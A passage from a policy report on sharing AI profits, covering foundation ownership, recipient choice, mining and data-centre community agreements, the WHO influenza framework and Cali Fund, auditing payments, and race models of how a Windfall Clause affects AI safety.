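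The evidence on profits is favourable but hard to interpret. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, studied listed companies around the world between 2001 and 2020. Foundation-owned companies earned a return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than comparable companies. This might be because founders gave foundations their best businesses. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had kept their stakes for an average of 44 years, and that few founders can see that far ahead. Their reply is reasonable, but lasting differences in company culture could still explain the higher returns. Industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped to fund both this research and the survival study.

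The main drawback may be slower growth. *Foundation ownership and firm growth* (Block and Fathollahi, 2022) matched 204 foundation-owned companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with similar companies. Sales at the foundation-owned companies grew 2.33% less per year, and the gap was widest among the fastest-growing companies. Block and Fathollahi think that foundations avoid the risks of very rapid growth because they have to preserve their assets. That caution helps a brewery last for a century, but it could seriously handicap an AI developer whose rivals are doubling in size.

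Studies also disagree about whether charitable foundations are good owners. Block, Jarchow and colleagues, in *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany*, found that companies owned by charitable foundations had weaker accounting results than those owned by foundations that benefit a family. Schröder and Thomsen found higher profit margins under charitable foundations in their international sample. A charitable purpose doesn't seem to make a business fail, but the foundation's board needs at least one member who understands the business.

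### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have argued that companies need protection of this kind because profit pressure wears down their social commitments, a process they call "amoral drift". If a clean company's shares trade at $100, a bidder that plans to cut costs by polluting might offer $110. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. With a million other shareholders, one person's decision will almost certainly not determine the outcome, so even a shareholder who dislikes pollution feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs may start polluting before a bidder appears. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximise profit.

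Hart and Zingales suggest that founders protect a company by taking power away from ordinary shareholders, through charter provisions, shares with unequal votes, or a board like that of a charitable foundation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* replies that shareholders may be the wrong people to worry about. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had no shareholders to answer to, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It took him back within days, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The employees held valuable equity, and Microsoft was both an investor and the supplier of OpenAI's computing power. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders", because they want profits and the company can't operate without them. Its explanation of what drove these events is speculative, as it acknowledges, but the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and still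 could not keep him out.

Foundations can resist takeovers for decades, as they have at Novo Nordisk and similar companies. But most of these companies are mature and can fund much of their growth from profits. Investors in a young company that must keep raising money may ask for votes in return.

Some economists would add that profit pressure is useful. Without owners who gain personally from good results, managers may become lazy or waste money on bad acquisitions. Schröder and Thomsen's results count against this, since the foundation-owned companies in their sample made better acquisitions than their peers, judging by share prices.

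If a company abandons its mission, a charity with 10% of the shares still gets 10% of the dividends, which may be more money than before. But if the charity also holds the deciding votes, its grants depend on the profits it is supposed to restrain. Patagonia reduces this conflict by giving the votes to a trust and the dividends to a separate body.

Another option is a form of debt that scholars call "flexible low yield paper". It pays little interest but converts into shares if the founders abandon the company's social mission. Investors and employees who push for that change would then own less of the company. The main doubt raised in the chapter is whether enough people would buy this debt, since they would be lending to a risky company for a low return. The contract would also have to define what counts as abandoning the mission and name someone other than the company to decide whether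 that has happened.

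## Choosing recipients and checking that they are paid

Someone has to decide who gets the money, whether a company contracts to pay it or transfers shares that produce it. The choice affects enforcement as well as fairness, because people who don't know that a company owes them anything won't complain when it fails to pay.

### Who should get the money

Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative rates, a company earning $3 trillion a year would owe about $356 billion. Shared equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, that would be $43 each. If the money went only to Americans, they would get about $1,050 each. If it went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*), they would get about $510 each. That is a lot of money in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income,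 where the average annual income is $1,145 or less.

A named community, such as the villages around a mine, is the easiest recipient to protect. It can sign a contract, hire a lawyer and check whether the promised clinic exists. Such an agreement works well if the harm is also local. But a translator may lose her job to AI in a city with no data centre, and an agreement with people who live near one would not help her.

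Paying the citizens of one country is also fairly simple, because a government has records of who they are and voters will notice if the money stops. But the leading AI companies are mostly in the United States and China, so this option would leave out most of the people AI affects. Paying the world's poorest people would probably do more good per dollar. However, they have no vote in the company's home country and most will never have heard of the commitment, so they need an organisation with standing to sue for them.

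People harmed by AI have a strong moral claim, but they are hard to identify. The United States long ran a programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Workers had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. The same test would be harder to apply to AI. If a call centre stops hiring but dismisses no one, the people it would have hired can't show that they lost anything. A scheme could avoid this problem by paying everyone in an occupation or region where employment has dropped sharply, though it would also pay some people whom AI didn't harm.

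The choice of recipients also depends on the motive for sharing across borders. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three: raising incomes in poorer countries, helping those countries develop AI on their own terms, and advancing the foreign policy of the states that lead in AI. The first favours giving to poor households, the second favours providing computing power and training to local institutions, and the third favours giving to friendly governments. A powerful state could also threaten to withdraw the benefits from a country that defied it.

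Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect sharing to entrench American and Chinese power unless other countries bargain together, and suggest that India could use the size of its market to demand better terms. They may be too pessimistic about cases where the benefit shared is money. A donor can easily switch off access to its AI systems, but it has much less leverage over payments if a contract fixes each country's share by formula and an independent body pays it out.

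Dennis and colleagues also consider whether sharing is redundant, since AI may spread through the market anyway. In January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, but the price of using AI was already falling quickly. Cheaper AI weakens the case for subsidised access but has little effect on the case for sharing profits, because people who have lost their wages still need an income.

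### Cash, services or grants

Dennis and colleagues point out that cash is the most flexible form of payment, and the evidence on it is good. In a paper published in 2022, Egger and colleagues studied one-time transfers of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in randomly chosen Kenyan villages. Each dollar transferred increased local economic activity by about $2.50, neighbours who received nothing also gained, and prices hardly rose.

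However, a household can't buy a power line or a disease laboratory with $1,000, and AI services are of little use in a village without electricity or internet access. Grants suit these shared needs better, but a committee has to choose the projects and may choose badly. A sensible division is to pay cash to individuals and keep grants for things people can only use together.

A company could pay individuals directly or send the money through governments. A recipient country's government may reasonably resent outsiders who bypass it and decide how a large sum enters its economy, but officials who handle the money may divert it. Money sent through the company's own government might never leave the country, since only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid in 2023.

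### Who sits on the distributing body

After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran the claims office, and BP paid his firm. The office paid more than $6 billion to over 200,000 claimants in about a year and a half, far faster than the courts would have. But in February 2011 a federal judge ordered Feinberg to stop calling himself neutral or completely independent of BP. Claimants needed to know that he was not completely independent when they decided whether to accept a final payment and give up their right to sue.

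The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gives recipients much more power. Donors hold ten of its board's 20 voting seats, and recipient countries, charities and affected communities hold the other ten. A decision that goes to a vote needs two-thirds of each group, so the donors can't outvote the recipients. The drawback is that either group can block a decision.

A body that distributes AI profits could copy this without giving the company a vote, because the company's role ends once it has paid. The body's members should have fixed terms and leave the room when their employer or community applies for money. The body also needs someone who understands the company's accounts, or it won't notice an underpayment.

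### Agreements with mining communities

The mining industry has more experience than any other of sharing money with named communities. A community development agreement is a contract that sets out what a mining company will do for the people around its mine. It usually covers jobs, training, purchases from local businesses, and spending on schools, roads or clinics. Some countries make these agreements compulsory. Kenya's 2017 regulations require large mines to spend at least 1% of their gross revenue under such an agreement.

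Under its agreement for the Ahafo gold mine in Ghana, Newmont paid a community foundation $1 for each ounce sold plus 1% of the mine's net profit. In a year with sales of 500,000 ounces and a profit of $200 million, the foundation would receive $2.5 million. If the mine sold as much gold but made no profit, the foundation would receive $500,000, which might keep its schools open but wouldn't pay for new ones.

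In Canada, Indigenous groups sign impact and benefit agreements with mining companies. The group typically agrees to support the mine, or at least not oppose it, in return for payments, jobs, contracts and a role in monitoring pollution. Companies sign because the government has a duty to consult Indigenous peoples, and opposition can delay a permit for years. In the Arctic territory of Nunavut, the Inuit land claims agreement requires an impact and benefit agreement before a major project can begin. Because the company needs their support, these communities have bargaining power that people who lose work to AI usually lack.

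The 1995 agreement for the Raglan nickel mine in northern Quebec was the first of these deals to share profits widely. Inuit receive 4.5% of the profits once the mine has recovered its initial investment. Most of the money goes to the two nearest villages, and the rest goes to others in the region. This is a reasonable compromise between paying the people who live closest to the mine and paying everyone with a claim to the land.

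Disputes usually go to senior managers and community leaders first, then to mediation, and finally to arbitration, where a private panel makes a binding decision. In 2017, arbitrators upheld the Qikiqtani Inuit Association's claim against Baffinland, the operator of the Mary River iron mine, over advance payments that the company disputed. The association, which had signed the agreement, had staff and lawyers, and a village with the same rights but without them might have recovered nothing.

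Many Canadian agreements are confidential. In a 2010 article, Ken Caine and Naomi Krogman argued that secrecy prevents communities from learning from one another's deals, while each company's negotiators know what it has paid elsewhere. Since 2017, Canadian law has required mining and oil companies to publish payments to Indigenous governments that total C$100,000 or more in a category in a year. Outsiders can therefore see how much a company paid, but if they can't read the agreement, they can't check whether that was the full amount owed.

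Secrecy also limits research on whether the agreements work. Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh, a political scientist who compared dozens of Australian agreements, found that what Aboriginal groups obtained ranged from substantial payments and environmental powers to almost nothing. Groups that were well organised and had good advice did better. This suggests that a law that only requires companies to sign agreements will produce many weak ones.

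The form of the benefit also matters. Fernando Aragón and Juan Pablo Rud studied households near Yanacocha, a large Peruvian gold mine, between 1997 and 2006. Real incomes rose when the mine hired and bought more locally. A 10% increase in its local purchases raised them by about 1.7%. They did not find that the extra tax money local governments received had raised household incomes. The result comes from one mine, and public works may take years to benefit households, but it is a good reason to measure what happens to families as well as how much money local governments receive.

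### Community agreements for data centres

Property developers in American cities sign similar contracts, called community benefits agreements. One of the best known dates from 2001, when a coalition of Los Angeles residents, unions and churches agreed not to oppose an entertainment district beside the Staples Center arena. In exchange, the developers accepted targets for local hiring and well-paid jobs, promised affordable housing and put $1 million towards parks.

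The 2005 agreement for Atlantic Yards, an arena and housing project in Brooklyn, shows why the choice of signatories matters. Some of the eight community groups that signed it received money from the developer, and critics said that they did not represent the neighbourhood. The agreement called for an independent monitor, but the developer never hired one. Only the groups that signed could have sued the developer over this, and those receiving its money had little reason to.

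AI data centres have brought these agreements to smaller towns. In 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre meant for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and the township settled. The settlement is a court-approved judgment, so the township can ask the judge to enforce it. It limits noise and water use and provides about $14 million: $8 million for fire departments, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund.

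The legal form is strong, but the payments are only about 0.2% of the cost of the project, which Related Digital valued at more than $7 billion, and they don't grow if the data centre becomes more profitable. The township also had a tiny budget and was negotiating under the threat of an expensive lawsuit. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, reached its own agreement with data centre developers later that year, covering water, noise and energy as well as money.

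Some companies make general promises to every town. In January 2026 Microsoft said that it would pay enough for electricity to avoid raising its neighbours' bills, and would not ask for local property tax breaks. A town that wants to rely on these promises should write them into the land sale, the permit or a contract while the company still needs permission to build.

Even a generous local agreement compensates people for living near the building but does not share the profits from the AI inside it. Those profits come from customers all over the world, so international schemes are a closer model for sharing them.

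### A framework that collects money and a fund that doesn't

Two such schemes ask companies to pay for biological material or data that came from many countries. The World Health Organization's (WHO) Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework began after Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a deadly bird flu virus in 2007, objecting that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford. WHO's member states adopted the framework in 2011. The Cali Fund, named after the Colombian city where countries agreed on it in 2024, is for companies that use digital sequence information, meaning genetic data from plants, animals and microbes.

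| | Influenza framework | Cali Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who should pay | Makers of influenza vaccines, drugs and tests that use WHO's laboratory network | Larger companies that use digital genetic data |
| Amount | $28 million a year in total, plus products promised by contract | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, as a suggestion |
| Who can compel it | WHO, for the products promised by contract | Nobody |
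| Money received | About $350 million since 2012 | $7,085 by October 2026 |
| Who benefits | Countries preparing for or facing an influenza pandemic | Developing countries, with at least half for Indigenous peoples and local communities |

WHO collects two kinds of benefit under its *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. The first is an annual cash contribution from manufacturers that use WHO's surveillance network, the laboratories that track influenza viruses around the world. Together, the companies pay half of what the network cost to run in 2010, and they divide that total among themselves largely according to their influenza sales. WHO spends most of the money on preparation, such as training laboratory staff, and keeps some for use in a pandemic.

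If the companies had paid $28 million every year from 2012 to 2025, WHO would have collected $392 million. *15 years of PIP implementation* reports a total of $350 million, roughly 90% of that, and lists 86 countries that have received support. The annual $28 million is based on costs in 2010, so it buys considerably less than it once did, and it doesn't rise with the companies' profits.

The second benefit comes from contracts that companies sign with WHO when they receive virus samples. A vaccine or drug manufacturer must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating about 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced, reserving a similar amount at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to a manufacturer in a poorer country. Disputes go to binding arbitration. WHO has signed more than 100 of these contracts, covering about 11% of future pandemic vaccine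 production. If manufacturers made 4 billion doses, WHO would get about 440 million, enough to give one dose to 5% of the world's population.

Nobody knows whether the companies would deliver, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. A contract with a manufacturer also doesn't stop a government from restricting exports. India restricted vaccine exports during the COVID-19 pandemic, which delayed hundreds of millions of doses meant for poorer countries. The contracts also depend on companies wanting physical samples, so a company that can design a vaccine from published genetic data may not need to sign one.

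The Cali Fund, which began operating in February 2025, was meant to close that kind of gap for genetic data in general. The guidelines apply to a company that exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A drug company with $50 billion in revenue and $10 billion in profit could pay either 1% of its profit ($100 million) or 0.1% of its revenue ($50 million), and would presumably choose the second. Paying on revenue is cheaper for any company with a profit margin above 10%, which includes many of the companies that can best afford to pay.

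The UN biodiversity fund's designers mentioned raising $1 billion a year, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). By October 20, 2026, three small companies had paid: the British firms Prozomix ($5,000) and TierraViva AI ($1,000), and the Belgian firm E-BIOM ($1,085). Two others had pledged a total of $3,571. At the rate the designers mentioned, the fund might have raised more than $1.6 billion by then, but no company was legally required to pay into it.

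Companies have said they aren't paying because they want to know how the fund will spend the money, and because they want countries to recognise its certificates so that they don't have to pay twice for the same resource. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI adds that a company may wonder why it should pay when its competitors don't. A legal minimum would solve that problem, but Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had a law encouraging companies to contribute, or was discussing one. Landry thinks the small total is not enough to call the fund a failure.

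Some of these complaints are fair, but better drafting might not satisfy the industry. In *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, Sherrington and Healy (2026) describe documents in which the drug industry's international federation called for a "radical rethink" of the reasons for having the fund. The federation told journalists that the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use genetic data to discover medicines.

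Countries discussed the rules again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* asked ministers whether companies should pay on their total revenue or only on products that use the data. The second option would let each company decide which products count, although it sounds fairer. The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and left the question for further study. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts. Their next meeting is in 2028, according to the Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), so the rates will probably stay voluntary until then unless individual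 governments act.

The draft has a much clearer rule for paying money out. The steering committee could start paying out before 2028 only if the fund had collected $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the rate of its first 20 months. Half of the $150 million would go to developing countries and countries moving to market economies. Of this $75 million, $15 million would be split equally, $7.5 million would favour countries with low incomes, and $52.5 million would be divided according to an index of each country's biodiversity. The other $75 million would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, including $7.5 million for those in rich countries. Communities could receive it through their government or through institutions they choose, subject to national law.

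The influenza framework does better mainly because WHO can trade access to its network's virus samples, which manufacturers need, whereas anyone can download genetic data without contributing to the Cali Fund. The framework also covers one small industry that knows the total it has to pay, so WHO can easily see which companies have not paid. An AI fund would have the same problem as the Cali Fund unless it controlled something that AI companies wanted, such as access to public data, computing sites or government contracts.

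### The unfinished pandemic annex

WHO's member states are trying to extend the influenza model to other dangerous diseases. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, for later. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the member states adopt the annex. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, and would donate at least half of that.

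The annex was due in May 2026, but countries extended the deadline by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing proposals, one from African countries and one from the European Union. Both include legally binding contracts but differ on who may hold the pathogens and genetic data, and on when a company that uses them starts to owe something. A company that could download the data anonymously would be almost impossible to bill, as the Cali Fund has found.

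Countries also disagree about how much of the contract to settle in advance. In December 2025, more than 80 states, many of them African, proposed draft standard contracts. Alternatively, the annex could set only minimum terms and WHO could negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. Standard contracts seem safer for recipients, because a manufacturer has the most bargaining power once a pandemic has started and everyone wants its product. Individual deals may attract companies that would refuse a standard contract.

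*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to cover and whether to exclude influenza because it has its own framework. The next round ended on November 13 without a finished text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that countries again promised to have the text ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Until it is ready, the 20% share does not bind any manufacturer.

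### Checking that the money arrives

An audit should begin with the amount owed, because confirming that the company paid $80 million would miss the shortfall if it owed $100 million. The recipient or the distributing body should choose the auditor, who needs access to the accounts of the whole corporate group to recalculate the base and apply the formula.

The company and the distributor should next publish their figures separately, so that the auditor can compare them. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, an international standard for oil, gas and mining, developed this method to compare what companies say they paid governments with what governments say they received. If an AI company reports paying $100 million and the distributor reports receiving $92 million, someone has to explain the $8 million difference. It might be a transfer that the company sent on the last day of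 the year and the distributor received the following year, or consultancy fees that the company counted as benefits.

Published accounts can be short. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows that by the end of 2025 the Cali Fund had received $1,000 from one named company, earned $7 in interest, paid a $10 fee and transferred nothing to any project. The office also updates its figures online every day. Journalists saw from these public figures that the fund was failing. An AI fund should publish the same details and name each organisation it pays, but protect the privacy of individuals who receive cash.

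The auditor also needs to check that the money reached the people it was meant for. Calling a random sample of recipients is cheap and can reveal payments to dead people or to clinics without nurses. Recipients need to be able to complain in their own language, without going through the person who may have cheated them, and to get a reply by a set deadline. If the reply doesn't satisfy them, they should be able to appeal to someone who works for neither the company nor the distributor.

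People should not have to give up other rights in order to complain. The mining company Barrick set up a programme to compensate women whom security guards had raped near its Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea. Women who accepted its compensation packages had to agree not to sue the company over the abuse. Human rights lawyers criticised this condition because many of the women were poor and had few alternatives.

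Local elites can capture a scheme even if the company pays in full. Sierra Leone began returning part of its diamond export tax to mining areas in 2001. Chiefs controlled much of the early spending, and some could not account for it. The government later tightened the rules as a result. Paying households directly makes capture harder. If a community needs a shared fund, residents should elect some of its board and be able to read its contracts.

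Several warning signs can also have innocent explanations, so each calls for a specific check.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A report is late | The company has changed auditors | Whether the payment arrived on time |
| The total rises while cash falls | Recipients asked for more services | Whether the company has started counting loans, staff time or products at list price |
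| The same few people win the grants or contracts | The community has few businesses | Who owns the winners, and whether they are related to board members |
| Money piles up unspent | The fund is saving for an emergency | Whether it has a written plan with dates |
| Nobody complains | The scheme works well | Whether a random sample of recipients has heard of it |

The contract should say what happens when a check fails. If a report is more than 60 days late, for example, the auditor could estimate the payment from public figures, and the company would owe that amount with interest until it proved that the true figure was lower. The company would then lose money by delaying. The distributor should face a penalty too, such as losing control of new grants until it accounts for the old ones, but another body should pay the recipients in the meantime.

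## Getting companies to sign, and the effect on competition

Auditors can check compliance only after a company signs a benefit-sharing agreement, and a for-profit company will want something in return for signing. The rewards are mostly indirect, while the cost is a share of the largest profits the company could ever make.

### What a company gains by signing

AI companies compete hard for researchers, some of whom have protested against their employers' projects, so signing the Windfall Clause might help with recruitment. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Signing one contract would probably save much less. Many AI researchers also own shares in their employer, so the clause would reduce their gains. Signing might also win over customers, but only if they believe the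 company will have to pay.

Fear of harsher laws could be a stronger motive. If one company earned trillions while millions of people lost their jobs, governments might tax it heavily or seize its assets. Suppose a company earning $3 trillion a year sees a 50% chance of a special 25% tax, which would cost it $750 billion. Under the clause's illustrative rates, it would owe about $356 billion. To pay for itself on these grounds alone, signing would have to cut the chance of the tax from 50% to about 3%, and no contract can stop a government from taxing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting a suitable tax replace the donation, which would keep the company from paying twice. An independent body would decide which taxes qualify.

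The best argument for signing is that a distant and unlikely obligation costs little today, while any goodwill begins immediately. But this attracts the wrong companies, because one with almost no chance of a windfall gives up almost nothing by signing, while the likely winner gives up a lot. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company's willingness to sign should fall as its prospects improve, which is why they consider the proposal urgent.

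### The investor's objection

Investors may prefer a company that hasn't signed, because it can offer them more of any windfall. The more responsible companies would then have less money for computing and be less likely to win.

The size of this handicap depends on how much of the company's value comes from a possible windfall. Suppose investors would value a company at $100 billion without the clause, and half of that comes from a small chance of earning $3 trillion a year. The clause would take 11.9% of those profits, so the company would be worth about $94 billion. To raise $10 billion, it would have to sell 10.6% of itself instead of 10%. A company could survive that, although the cost would recur each time it raised money and would be higher if investors expected profits in the 50% band.

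O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the company could pay in shares instead of cash. Paying in shares makes little difference to investors. A company that owes $1 billion can give the recipient $1 billion of new shares, or sell those shares on the market and hand over the cash. Existing shareholders own the same fraction of the company either way.

Their other reply is that the company could sell new investors preferred shares that rank ahead of the recipient. That ranking usually matters when a company fails, but a failing company owes the recipient nothing under the clause. Investors care about their share of the profits if the company is enormously successful, and preferred shares can protect that share only by reducing what the older shareholders or the recipient get.

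A company could instead exempt all shares issued after it signs. If it had 80 shares at signing and later sold 10 more, the top rate on its total profit would fall from 50% to 44.4%. If it sold 720 more, the top rate would fall to 5%, and it could then buy back the original 80. An exemption generous enough to satisfy every new investor would eventually leave the clause with no effect. It seems better to give the recipient a special class of shares at signing, worth little unless there is a windfall. New investors can then see the claim and account for it in the price they offer.

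Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is a rough test of the objection. A month earlier, the company had announced a plan to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a base (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). Investors still paid $83 a share, above the advertised range of $70 to $78 (Vonk, *Anthropic goes public*, 2026). Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

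Investors may have tolerated the plan partly because its later steps come after the shares have risen in value. A shareholder whose stake rose by 50% and then lost 2% to the fund would still be 47% better off. The plan clearly did not drive capital away, though nobody knows what price the shares would have sold for without it, and some of the buyers were suppliers with other reasons to invest.

### How sharing the prize changes the race

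Sharing windfall profits might also make companies more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to an existing mathematical model of a race to build transformative AI, AI powerful enough to change most of society irreversibly.

Each company in the model has a capability, which is how fast it could develop the technology if it ignored safety. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that company wins. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every company with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", so losing is as good as winning when *e* is 0 and as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

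Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2. Winning is worth about *s* − 0.2 to the runner-up and losing is worth 0.5*s*, so the runner-up does better by overtaking whenever *s* is above 0.4. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

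Now suppose the winner must give away a share *τ* of the prize. Companies may not value the donation as much as money they keep, and the model measures this with "donation enmity", *d*. If *d* is 0.2, a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to every company, whichever one wins. If the winner gives away half, winning is worth 0.9 and losing is worth 0.65, assuming no disaster. Losing has become more bearable, so the runner-up is less eager to cut corners and the leader can afford to be more careful. If *Δ* is the leader's advantage in capability, its safety is:

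s = Δ(1 − τd) / (e(1 − τ)), up to a maximum of 1

The table applies this to the same two companies. The 11.9% row uses the share of profit that a company earning $3 trillion would owe under the Windfall Clause's illustrative rates.

| Share of prize given away | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 11.9% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
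| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Both companies gain from giving more away, because a smaller share of a safe prize is worth more to them than all of a prize that a disaster will probably destroy. But the effect at 11.9% is small, and the rates that O'Keefe and colleagues chose to reassure companies are too low to improve safety much in this example.

Companies can also gain if they sign before knowing who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two companies would each be better off promising to donate the entire prize, provided donation enmity was no higher than about 0.4. More competitors make the race more dangerous, so companies have more to gain from a truce. By the model's formula, the limit rises to about 0.67 with five companies. At that level, they would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than see the money donated.

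Bova and colleagues also seem too optimistic in concluding that companies will rarely want to withdraw once they learn one another's capabilities. A leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win, so the clause costs it money and gives it nothing in return. In their main example, the leader is that far ahead about 56% of the time with two companies and about 24% of the time with five. If such a leader withdrew, the race would be no more dangerous, but the intended recipients would lose the money. The contract therefore has to bind the winner even when it no longer benefits the winner. Even a leader that gains from the clause would prefer a weaker one, so the signatories should not be able to amend it among themselves.

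### Does the AI industry in 2026 fit the model?

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed (an assurance contract), so no company has to fear being the only one to pay. American companies can agree on a common text, since Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. But the accord covers safety controls and audits and sets no penalties, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). A promise to give away profits is harder to make, and Chinese developers would have to join too.

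A newer model suggests the pledge would need to be large. Gan considers three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe, which is 75% at full speed in the main scenario. They race through the last stages of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. If arriving early mattered half as much for winning the prize, they would take about 29 months and the risk would fall to 49%. By Gan's formula, a clause would have the same effect if it took two thirds of the prize and the labs placed no value on the donations. A flat charge on everything the labs earn would have no effect, because it would shrink the winner's prize and the losers' earnings in the same proportion. This favours rates that rise steeply with profit, though the model's inputs are illustrative rather than estimates.

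The clause also depends on companies believing that they share a serious danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up or pause at any time. The companies always race if the risk of disaster is low, but racing at full speed is no longer a stable outcome if the risk is high enough. The heads of several leading developers seem to take the danger seriously. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest capabilities, which AI developers do for months at a time.

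Real people may respond to danger less than the players in these models do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option however risky it was. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and participants who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. A laboratory game is very different from corporate decision-making, but the result is a reason to doubt that companies will become much more careful just because the prize is smaller.

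Competition does not always reduce safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds that companies selling products built on the same AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, although the model's provider may invest too little. The study covers harms that customers can notice and avoid, such as toxic output and misinformation, but customers have much less influence over the risk of a catastrophe.

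The industry also has more than one winner. NVIDIA reached the clause's lowest paying band by selling chips to competing developers, without winning the race itself. Some rivals also own shares in one another. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares around the time of the listing, according to Zinner, so it would gain if Anthropic won. Such shareholdings already serve part of the clause's purpose, but only for companies rich enough to buy them.

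### A prize for the chief executive

The clause could make the race worse if the winning company's chief executive decides where the money goes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay from 2023, points out that control of a huge charitable fund may be worth more to a rich founder than the profits given up to create it. A founder who owned 10% of a company with annual profits of $3 trillion would have a claim to $300 billion a year before tax. Under the clause this would fall to $264 billion, but the founder might also direct $356 billion of donations. The founder couldn't spend the donations on personal luxuries but could spend them on political causes, about which rival founders often disagree strongly.

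The model by Bova and colleagues can represent this problem. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize and values donated money as much as money it keeps, while the runner-up dislikes the winner's causes so much that it values each donated dollar at only 20 cents. For the two companies in the table, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 40% without a clause to 31% with one.

An independent trust removes this motive, because the winner and the losers have equally little control over the money. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a fund whose managers come from different countries and can't approve grants that mainly benefit their own. In the discussion below the essay, its writer answers that a company's management would probably still have a lot of say over who runs the trust. The worry is fair, since Anthropic announced its plan without saying who would oversee the fund or who would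 benefit, according to EconoTimes. People outside the company should therefore choose the trustees, and the contract should name the beneficiaries before anyone knows who will win. If every company names the same beneficiaries, such as all the world's people in equal shares, no founder needs to fear which causes a rival would fund.

### When rivals agree to share profits

An agreement that every competitor signs may break competition law, because rivals that share profits have less reason to compete. An AI company that cuts its prices and takes $10 billion of profit from a rival normally keeps the $10 billion. If the two pool their profits and split them equally, the company gains nothing from the price cut and may as well keep its prices high. In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled that profit pooling between two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, was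 illegal.

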